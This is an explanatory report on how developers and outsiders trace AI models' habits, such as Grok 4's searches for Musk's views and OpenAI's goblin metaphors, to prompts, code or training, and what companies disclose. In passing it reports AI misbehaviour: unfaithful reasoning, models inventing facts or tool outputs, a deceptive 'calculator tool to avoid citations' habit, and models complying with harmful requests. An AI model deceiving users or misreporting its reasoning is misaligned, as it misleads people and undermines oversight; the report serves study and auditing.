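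In a test based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the method correctly classified all 50 pairs of prompts, including 37 pairs in which the prompts differed and 13 in which they were identical. But new weights could also change the model's answers, so the test cannot show what the company changed in a live product. It also could not have explained the Musk searches, which users noticed within two days of the release, when there was no earlier behaviour to compare them with.

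### Visible reasoning

Grok's visible reasoning listed its searches and gave some reasons for them. The list is good evidence of what Grok searched for, because it came with the pages and posts that the searches returned. The reasons are much less certain. In Willison's run, the stated reason was Musk's influence, while in the run that Engadget quoted, it was that xAI had built Grok. Both reasons may have contributed to the searches, or neither may have.

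Users may not have seen the full reasoning. xAI's developer guide, *Model Capabilities*, says the company encrypts the reasoning it returns. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, says current Grok models show only a summary. The short headings and bullet points in Willison's run also look like a summary.

A model's full reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses it says so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. It adds that reasoning models are still more faithful than other models, meaning that what they write more closely matches the real causes of their answers.

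*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing that a model's reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, such as working through a hard calculation. Deciding whose opinion to look up probably takes much less reasoning, so this finding gives little support to Grok's stated reasons.

There is evidence that the choice to call a tool sometimes precedes the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on the internal activity of two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. These early predictions agreed with predictions from the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time.

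The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Steering with an unrelated vector reversed none.

The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available changed the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two other language models, used as judges, gave matching classifications for 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, both judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user intentions to support the call.

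However, the researchers kept steering the models while they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found a different pattern when predicting unnecessary calls by Qwen3-4B. It scored the predictions by average precision, which is close to 1 when nearly all the cases ranked as most likely are correct. The score rose from 0.08 at the end of the prompt to 0.68 at the end of the reasoning, so the decision to make an unnecessary call mostly took shape during the reasoning.

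Reasoning can also change a model's answer directly. For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues asked three open models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning telling the model to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, and ran each question 100 times per condition. The obvious choice appeared in over 99 per cent of normal answers, but in 7 to 44 per cent after the insertion. Grok's comment about Musk's influence could therefore have affected its answer, even if the comment did not prompt the search.

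### Asking the model why

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the item out. Some of the inserted sentences gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme reason, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The table shows the share of replies in which the model acknowledged the inserted reason.

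| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

In the other replies, the models usually gave a different reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Some of DeepSeek-R1's figures may be too low, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the question after every run or only when the item was missing. If they asked every time, DeepSeek-R1's rates among the relevant runs could be as high as 7 and 63 per cent. The result for extreme reasons would barely change.

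Explanations do better when researchers test whether they help predict a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different case, such as an older patient, with and without its explanation. If *A* is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *B* the accuracy with it, the score is

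(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent removes a third of the errors, so it scores 33 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent across 7,000 pairs of cases, so their explanations contained information about how they decided.

Much of that information did not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers substituted an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average scores for five families of models were 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations. Self-explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that others lack, but an explanation from another model that gave the same answer is nearly as useful.

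Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. Scores also varied by subject, from 43 per cent on diabetes cases to 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, which are much closer to the question Grok was asked about Israel.

Other experiments on self-knowledge have mixed results. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses one in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using random weights for different attributes. The models' reports of those weights correlated with the weights that governed their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess them. But fine-tuning may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they could recall without observing how they made a decision. In another experiment, cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predicted their own temperature setting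 no better than other models'.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares these findings with classic psychology experiments in which participants confidently gave the wrong reasons for their choices.

Grok's explanations of its own behavior are also weak evidence because it can search for what other people say about it. If someone had asked Grok 4 in mid-July why it searched for Musk's views, it might have found Willison's guess and repeated it. The answer would then have seemed to confirm the guess without adding any evidence.

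Finke and Casper showed a later model, Grok 4.3, a blog post about the searches and asked how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI. It replied that no change was needed, because this was "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed. The researchers had selected this reply as an especially favourable one. Grok 4.3 had no access to what had happened inside Grok 4, so its reply is better evidence of how Grok 4.3 treats xAI than of why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views.

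## Tracing a habit to the training that produced it

A company that keeps its training records can investigate a habit in ways that outsiders can't. It can test earlier checkpoints, check which rewards favoured the habit, search the fine-tuning data, estimate which examples influenced the model, and retrain the model without the suspected cause.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation, into why the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This habit involved word choice rather than tool use, but a developer could investigate a search habit in much the same way.

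### The goblin investigation

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase didn't seem especially alarming until GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned the creatures even more.

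Most of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" came from responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose. Its system prompt instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without it. The cause could have been the prompt, the training for that personality, or the kinds of questions Nerdy users tended to ask.

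OpenAI then examined its reinforcement learning by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but that percentage requires at least 21. If the words had no effect on the score and the datasets were independent, outputs with them would score higher in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

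This still didn't explain the goblins in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate had tripled from 2 to 6 per cent with the prompt, it would also have roughly tripled without it, perhaps from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, but a model uses the same weights with every prompt, so training with one prompt can affect its responses to others. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training.

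Finally, OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### How a prompted habit became a learned default

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some playful outputs mentioned goblins, so training made the model more likely to mention them. Developers then reused the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learned to imitate the habit directly. After that, it mentioned goblins even without the Nerdy prompt.

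OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, even though it never launched with the personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt that banned mentioning the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

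A prompt ablation would therefore have produced different results for the two models. For GPT-5.4 responses that used the Nerdy prompt, removing the prompt would have removed most of the goblins, but GPT-5.5 had no Nerdy prompt to remove.

Most of the evidence for this account is correlational. The closest thing to an experiment is the retirement of the personality, which supports the claim that the prompt contributed to GPT-5.4's goblin mentions. OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward and with everything else the same, so another reward or a change in the training data could also have raised mentions both with and without the prompt. Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data shows that GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit there, but not how much that data contributed. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data as part of the same fix, so even a later model without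 goblins wouldn't show which change mattered more.

I think the explanation is probably right about the reward, because the concentration in Nerdy responses and the audit of scores both support it. The role of the fine-tuning data is less certain.

### Comparing checkpoints

Testing checkpoints takes little compute compared with training. Fewer than 4,000 requests would be enough to test ten checkpoints for a rise in call rate from 40 to 50 per cent. The developer must have saved the checkpoints, and should give each one the same prompt, tools and settings.

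Comparing a model's training checkpoints shows when a habit appeared. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well four post-training checkpoints of OLMo 3, a fully open model, could tell sources with fabricated statistics from sound ones. They barely could. On a scale where 0 means no distinction, the score was 0.02 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after the last round of reinforcement learning. Later training therefore didn't create this weakness, but the base model wasn't tested, so it could have come from either pre-training or supervised fine-tuning.

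A clear jump between two checkpoints doesn't identify the cause, because each stage of training combines many examples, rewards and settings. Comparing models trained in separate branches from the same base model can help. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, some with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and some without the fine-tuning. If a search habit appeared only in the first group, reinforcement learning alone would be an unlikely cause. The study also tests reasoning models with their reasoning switched off, to separate the effect of the output format from that of the weights.

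### Finding changes without knowing what to look for

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because somebody had already noticed them. Automatic comparison of model versions, often called model diffing, can find changes that nobody has thought to measure. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of responses. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers tested these summaries on 500 new prompts.

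The method found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. But the method missed another model's planted habit of assuming that the user was a woman, which almost never showed in responses to these prompts. A comparison could miss a new search habit in the same way if few of its prompts gave the model a reason to search, or if it covered only the final answers and not the tool calls.

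Software can compare the tool calls too. *NovaFabric* (2026) aligns the records of two agent runs and reports where they differ. In a test with 140 pairs of records, each with one planted change such as an added or removed call, it found every change and reported no false ones. Real runs would be harder to compare, since they often differ in several places by chance.

Other methods examine the models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models' internal features, and *TuCo* (2025) uses the pre-trained model to measure how much fine-tuning contributed to a single response. A developer could not use either result to identify which training examples to remove.

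OpenAI has also run its simulated-deployment test on roughly 100,000 public conversations, grading five of its models for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour it already knew about. One of the company's checks is for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists as a deceptive behaviour that the company's earlier research reported in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The card does not state a cause for it.

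Success rates in this field may overstate how well the methods work, because researchers often test them on models with planted habits. *The Model Organism Lottery* suggests such models may be unrealistically easy to diagnose. Results on harder tests have been worse. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes 2025 auditing competitions in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden reward-model biases, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

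### Auditing the rewards

A reward audit needs no new training if the developer has saved the model's attempts and their scores. It compares attempts at the same task, much as reinforcement learning does. If attempts that mention goblins score higher, that is therefore good evidence that training pushed the model towards mentioning them, even if the word itself didn't earn the higher score. An attempt might score well because it is playful throughout, and training would still make all of its words more likely, including "goblin". The audit can't show how much of the final habit came from this push.

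A developer who doesn't know what a reward favours can search for patterns automatically. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) and found six candidate biases, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Some biases are harder to describe, such as those based on similarity to a familiar model's style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that this similarity explains about 1 per cent of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4 to 16 per cent for some individual models.

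A reward can also pass on a preference that no word search would find. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which a second model scored. They had given this judge a favourite animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants. The model in training received only the scores and never saw the animal's name. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, including some where it wrote only numbers, the trained model's preferences moved towards the judge's animal, compared with a run in which the judge preferred another one.

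The effects were small. One typical shift changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7 per cent. But when Kim and Choi retrained the model after removing only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared. Retraining in this way gives much stronger evidence of cause than an audit can.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one reward bias can redirect training towards another, and proves that a broad class of standard reward tests can't reliably detect this. A company that stops rewarding unnecessary searches should therefore check the retrained model for new habits.

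### Searching the fine-tuning data

Counting how often a word appears in a dataset takes very little work, but someone has to read the results, as OpenAI's example of the word "frog" shows. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the habit from those examples.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of evidence to explain a tool habit in Tülu 3, another open model. Tülu 3 sometimes answers maths problems by writing code for sympy, a Python library, and inventing the output, because it has no way to run the code. One maths dataset accounted for 6.8 per cent of its fine-tuning data, and 65 per cent of the responses in that dataset used sympy. The dataset's prompts also contained LaTeX, a notation for equations, far more often than prompts in the other maths datasets did (23 per cent compared with 0.07 per cent).

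The researchers suspected that Tülu 3 had learned to associate LaTeX with sympy. When they added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50 per cent. Its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. The habit had survived a later round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. The experiment changed the prompts, so it shows that LaTeX triggers the habit, but the link to the dataset is inferred from the matching pattern in the data.

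A developer who doesn't know what to search for can start from an odd response, using TURF, a tool built by Murray and colleagues. A language model first describes ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in the training data. TURF then finds the 1,000 response features most similar to the odd part of the new response, and counts which features were common in the prompts paired with those responses. When Tülu 3 wrote code that nobody had asked for, TURF linked this to formal words in the user's request. About 85 per cent of the uses of the formal word "elucidate" in the training data came from a single coding dataset.

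Describing the data takes the most work, since Tülu 3 had about 940,000 fine-tuning examples, but the developer has to do it only once. Small groups of examples can matter too. Tülu 3 learned from just 220 prompts that it was made by the research institute Ai2, and it then sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models.

### Estimating which examples mattered

Data attribution gives each training example a score for its influence on a particular output. The best-known approach, the influence function, estimates what would happen if the developer trained the model again without that example. For a training example *z* and an output *q*, the score is

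*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

Here *g* is the gradient, which describes how the model's error on a piece of text changes as its weights change. *H* describes how the gradient of the average training error changes with the weights. Roughly, the score is high when learning from *z* would also make *q* more likely. *H* is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

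Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these against retraining. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern from the training data, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test cases that only the first model got right. For each case, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training examples contained the pattern.

| What the model had learned | Best share of relevant examples in the top ten |
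|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "which ran girls?" | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as which country a city is in | 35% |

Some of the remaining examples were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But for "himself" and "herself", a simple keyword search found relevant examples every time, compared with 30 per cent for the best influence method. A developer should probably try a keyword search first.

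These models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and reproducing the whole study would take about 730 GPU-hours. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the scores describe only the training run that produced them and may not carry over to a run with a different random seed.

Sindlinger and colleagues mostly ranked examples by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. A developer could study a search habit the same way, ranking examples by how much more they influence a reply that opens with a search than a direct answer to the same question.

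### Retraining without the suspected cause

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, combines most of these steps. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from after preference training on about 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The earlier checkpoint refused certain harmful requests, but the later one often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

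Goodfire averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between complying and refusing, then ranked the training pairs by how closely they matched that average. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
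|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that had written it | 84% |

The researchers also removed random pairs for comparison, because training on less data could itself have changed the behaviour. Ranking the pairs with the probe cost about $30 in computing time once the probe existed. A method based on gradients cost about $320, and asking a language model to judge every pair cost $500. The two more expensive methods did better when the researchers removed a small number of pairs, but the probe did better when they removed 30,000.

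Of these methods, only retraining tests the cause directly. Goodfire's result shows that the removed pairs, as a group, contributed to the behaviour, but not that every pair did or that nothing else contributed.

It also matters whether developers remove training examples or add them. Tülu 3 sometimes denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because about 250 training examples reject false claims of the same form, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples, and the false denials became rarer as the number fell. Adding examples that accept true claims also reduced the denials, but that result alone would have shown only that new data can suppress the habit.

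When retraining doesn't remove a habit, the suspected data may still be responsible. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted habits, including a fondness for goblins, in 5 per cent of a model's fine-tuning and preference data. They tried four ways to stop the model from learning each habit. Removing the relevant words from the data was less reliable for broad traits, which don't depend on a few recognisable words. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which summarises the same research, ordinary preference data also taught models to invent web links on sensitive topics, and the researchers could only partly reverse this.

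Goodfire could run these tests because OLMo's data, checkpoints and training recipes are public (Ai2, 2026). If full retraining would cost too much, a developer can repeat only the last stages or use a smaller model, but the smaller model may not learn the same habit.

### Tracing a rise in web searches

Suppose an assistant's search rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent with a new model, and ablations have ruled out the code and the prompt as causes. The company first checks where the extra searches are concentrated and finds that users who chose a "Scholar" style send 4 per cent of requests but account for half of the searches on questions the model can answer from memory.

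The developer then runs the same questions on each saved checkpoint, with and without the Scholar prompt. Every checkpoint gets the same stored search results, so changes on the web can't affect the comparison. If the call rate rises during reinforcement learning under both prompts, the developer next checks the rewards.

Searches are harder to audit than goblins because a search can make an answer better. The company therefore needs to examine each part of the reward separately. These are invented average scores for attempts at the same questions:

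| Part of the reward | With a search | Without a search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.81 | 0.80 | +0.01 |
| Scholarly style | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.50 |

Searching barely improves the answers here but greatly raises the style score, perhaps because the scorer gives higher scores to answers with citations. An audit of the total reward alone would have shown that training favoured searching, but not why.

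The fine-tuning data is easier to check for tool calls than it was for goblins, because tool calls have a fixed format that software can count. Deciding which calls were unnecessary is harder, but the company can mark the questions that the model usually answers correctly without search. If an earlier model wrote many of the unnecessary searches in that data, the habit could return in the next model even after the company corrects the style reward, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5.

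To test both suspected causes, the company can go back to the checkpoint before fine-tuning and train four versions: one with the original data and reward, one with only the data changed, one with only the reward changed, and one with both changed. It should replace the unnecessary searches with direct answers to the same questions, so that the amount of data stays the same. If its budget allows, it should also repeat each run with different random seeds. Suppose the call rate is 45 per cent in the original version, 41 with the new data, 33 with the new reward and 30 with both. The style reward would then be the main cause of the rise, and the copied searches a smaller one.

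## What developers document and what is missing

Retraining experiments need records that only the developer holds, so everyone else has to work from what the developer publishes. As of late 2026, developers publish a good deal about code, some information about prompts, and very little about training.

### System prompts

A published system prompt is the most direct public evidence of whether a written instruction caused a habit. Anthropic has published prompts for the Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The published text left out the tool instructions in 2025 and still does. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't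 publish, so a reader trying to find out why Claude searched can't see the prompt it was using.

Text can also move out of public view. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 included rules for using a tool that ends conversations with abusive users, but the one for Fable 5.1 didn't mention the tool. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about it. The reply gave detailed rules and attributed them to extra blocks of text that follow the core prompt, including one about web search. A model's description of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. Someone who compared only the published prompts would have concluded that Anthropic had deleted the rules.

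Published system prompts sometimes explain a search. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes the Claude Opus 5 prompt's passage on the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. The passage includes an instruction to check for newer information when search is available. If Opus 5 searches after a question about those controls, this instruction is a likely cause.

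xAI puts its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. xAI describes the collection as prompts for its Grok chat assistant and for the Grok bot on X. The company published them in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt led Grok to make racially charged statements, and added its changes to Grok 4's prompt that July. The collection also includes text that xAI inserts into requests sent through its API. But when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026, the latest update was from December 2025. The collection is good evidence about what xAI told Grok in 2025 and poor evidence about anything newer.

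The same index found no public system prompts for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the other five companies. That seems right for their chat products, but the prompts for some coding tools are public. Willison links to OpenAI's instructions for Codex, including the ban on goblins, and to the source code of Mistral's coding agent, which keeps its prompts in separate, readable files.

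OpenAI also appears to add hidden text, including the current date, to API requests. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, even when he supplied his own system prompt. Knowing the date could affect how often the model searches.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and whoever runs it chooses the prompt. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that DeepSeek doesn't disclose the prompt for its own service. So a developer who runs DeepSeek's model can control its entire input and still not know why DeepSeek's app searches the web.

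The table shows the position in June 2026, except that Anthropic's prompt entry is from November.

| Company | System prompt for its chat product | Detailed behaviour specification | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version, for some chats without web search | Public | Signed |
| OpenAI | Not public | Public | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | None | Signed |
| xAI | On GitHub, last updated December 2025 | None | Signed the safety chapter only |
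| DeepSeek | Not public | None | No public stance |

### Tool descriptions and developer guides

Tool descriptions are harder to find than system prompts. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude to list its tools and got 23, including one for sports data and one for displaying recipes. Anthropic doesn't publish these tools' descriptions. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, has what are purportedly the full instructions for OpenAI and Google models, including their rules for using tools.

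Developer guides thoroughly cover code, the first possible origin of these habits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google explain the settings that let developers force, forbid or limit tool calls. They reveal much less about which settings they use in their own apps.

The guides are also vague about where a model's judgement comes from. According to Anthropic's web search guide, Claude searches for recent news, current prices and facts about people or organisations that might have changed, but answers directly when a request draws on established facts, asks for creative writing or is only a greeting. The guide doesn't explain what produces this pattern. Anthropic may train Claude to behave this way, send it written rules along with the tool, or do both. The description might even summarise what Anthropic's staff saw Claude do.

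Developers can't tell from their own request whether a model's web-search habits are programmed or learned. They write the descriptions for tools they build themselves, but for Anthropic's web search they send only the tool's type, its name and any optional settings, and Anthropic supplies whatever description the model reads.

Developers could estimate how much text comes with the web search tool by sending "hello" with and without the tool and comparing the input token counts Anthropic reports. This would work only if Anthropic includes that text in its counts.

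Developers could run a better test by building a second search tool with a short, neutral description and sending the same few hundred questions with each tool. If Claude searched in response to the same kinds of question with both, the pattern would probably come from training. If the pattern disappeared with the second tool, Anthropic's text would be the likelier cause, though Claude might have had special training with Anthropic's tool. Anthropic could make this test unnecessary by stating the cause in its guide.

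### Behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification describes how a company wants its models to act, so it is evidence about what the company deliberately trained them to do. The Future of Life Institute found detailed public specifications from only two of the nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has promised one.

OpenAI's Model Spec is about 28,000 words long. The people who rate responses for training use it as a guide, and OpenAI has taught some models to reason about it before they answer. The specification ranks developers' instructions above users' and, within the same level, later instructions above earlier ones. If a system prompt tells the assistant to look up every date, then later tells it to answer historical questions from memory, OpenAI intends the model to follow the second instruction. If the model keeps searching, the specification is evidence that OpenAI didn't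 want this. No experiment on the model could show what OpenAI wanted.

Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's constitution, favours good judgement over strict rules, so it is less likely to show whether Anthropic wanted Claude to run a particular search.

A model can also memorize a specification during training. In 2025 a user extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5's weights, not its prompt, describing the character Anthropic wanted the model to have. Anthropic confirmed that the document was genuine and that it had been used in supervised training. So a rule about searching that a model recites isn't necessarily in its system prompt, and deleting the prompt might not remove the rule.

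### System cards and release notes

System cards report much more about what a model does than about why it does it. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. That finding is useful to developers who write prompts, but it doesn't identify the training that caused the behavior.

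OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking explains in general terms that reinforcement learning taught the model to think before answering, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. This description of the training doesn't mention tool calls.

However, the same card explains unusually clearly where one tool habit comes from. When GPT-5.4 operates a computer, it should sometimes ask the user to confirm an action first. OpenAI had previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model. For GPT-5.4, it moved the policy into the system message and trained the model to follow whatever policy it finds there, along with any policy the developer supplies. OpenAI says this lets it correct the policy quickly and lets developers adjust it.

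If GPT-5.4 asks for too many confirmations, a developer knows to check the written policy first. A similar paragraph about web search would be just as helpful.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published agent-specific system cards for just 4 of 30 agents, and no internal safety results for 25.

Release notes mainly help developers see when something changed. Anthropic's *Release notes* record the launch of Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and changes to Claude's memory a week earlier. If an assistant began to search more on 1 September, the new model would be a likely cause, but so would the new prompt that came with it. Some changes are missing from the notes. In 2025, Willison had to figure out for himself how two new features of the Claude apps worked, because Anthropic had announced them only in short posts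 on Twitter.

### Training records

Outsiders know least about the three origins that involve training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the indicators had also changed and some were stricter, which may explain some of the drop. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

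Several of the indicators would help someone trace a search habit. Some cover synthetic data, which is training text written by AI models, and others cover the instructions companies give to the people who write training examples. A habit could have started with examples from a model that searched too much, or with an instruction to cite a source for every fact.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points, Alibaba 26 and IBM 95. Ai2's OLMo models remain an exception because their data and checkpoints are public.

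### What regulators can see

Developers give regulators some records that the public can't read. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since then, the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code.

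Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter send a report on each of their most powerful models to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator. The report must include a high-level description of the training method and data, a description of how the company intends the model to behave, and the system prompt. The company can withhold parts of the report only if national security law requires it. Because the company can send the report through a secure channel instead of a public link, the regulator may have a system prompt that users have never seen.

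The EU GPAI Code of Practice is unclear about which system prompt a company must provide when it has several. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the company must provide the prompts for all its own products that use the model. On that reading, Anthropic would have to send the AI Office the prompts for chats with web search turned on. Chan also suggests comparing the prompts companies submit with those outsiders have extracted. The code defines a system prompt as the instructions and context a model receives before the user's interaction begins, which seems broad enough to include tool descriptions.

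The report, however, is meant to help the AI Office judge large-scale risks. Chan thinks its account of intended behaviour needs to cover only what significantly affects those risks. That might include an agent acting without permission, but it wouldn't include an assistant looking up too many birth dates. A company has to update its report if it has reason to think that a change, such as a new tool or further training, seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. With a few exceptions, it also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months if those models' capabilities or tendencies have changed.

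In the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), companies commit to keeping their model documentation up to date and to giving relevant information to businesses that build on their models. A travel company that uses someone else's model might therefore receive details that its customers don't.

California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, the deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both when people are in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to escape control counts as an incident only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI classes calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator, as deceptive, but developers would probably not have to report it because it would be hard to argue that it shows such a risk.

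### Why companies withhold details

Companies seem to have said little publicly about why they keep this information secret. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that people often regard system prompts as the "secret sauce" of AI products, and that companies usually guard them closely. On this view, a competitor could copy a good prompt.

But competitors can already read extracted prompts, so secrecy may do more to deny ordinary users a confirmed copy than to protect the prompts from rivals. Publishing most of its prompts also hasn't obviously hurt Anthropic, which Wan and colleagues describe as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for training data and rewards, which cost far more to develop and which outsiders usually can't get by asking the model.

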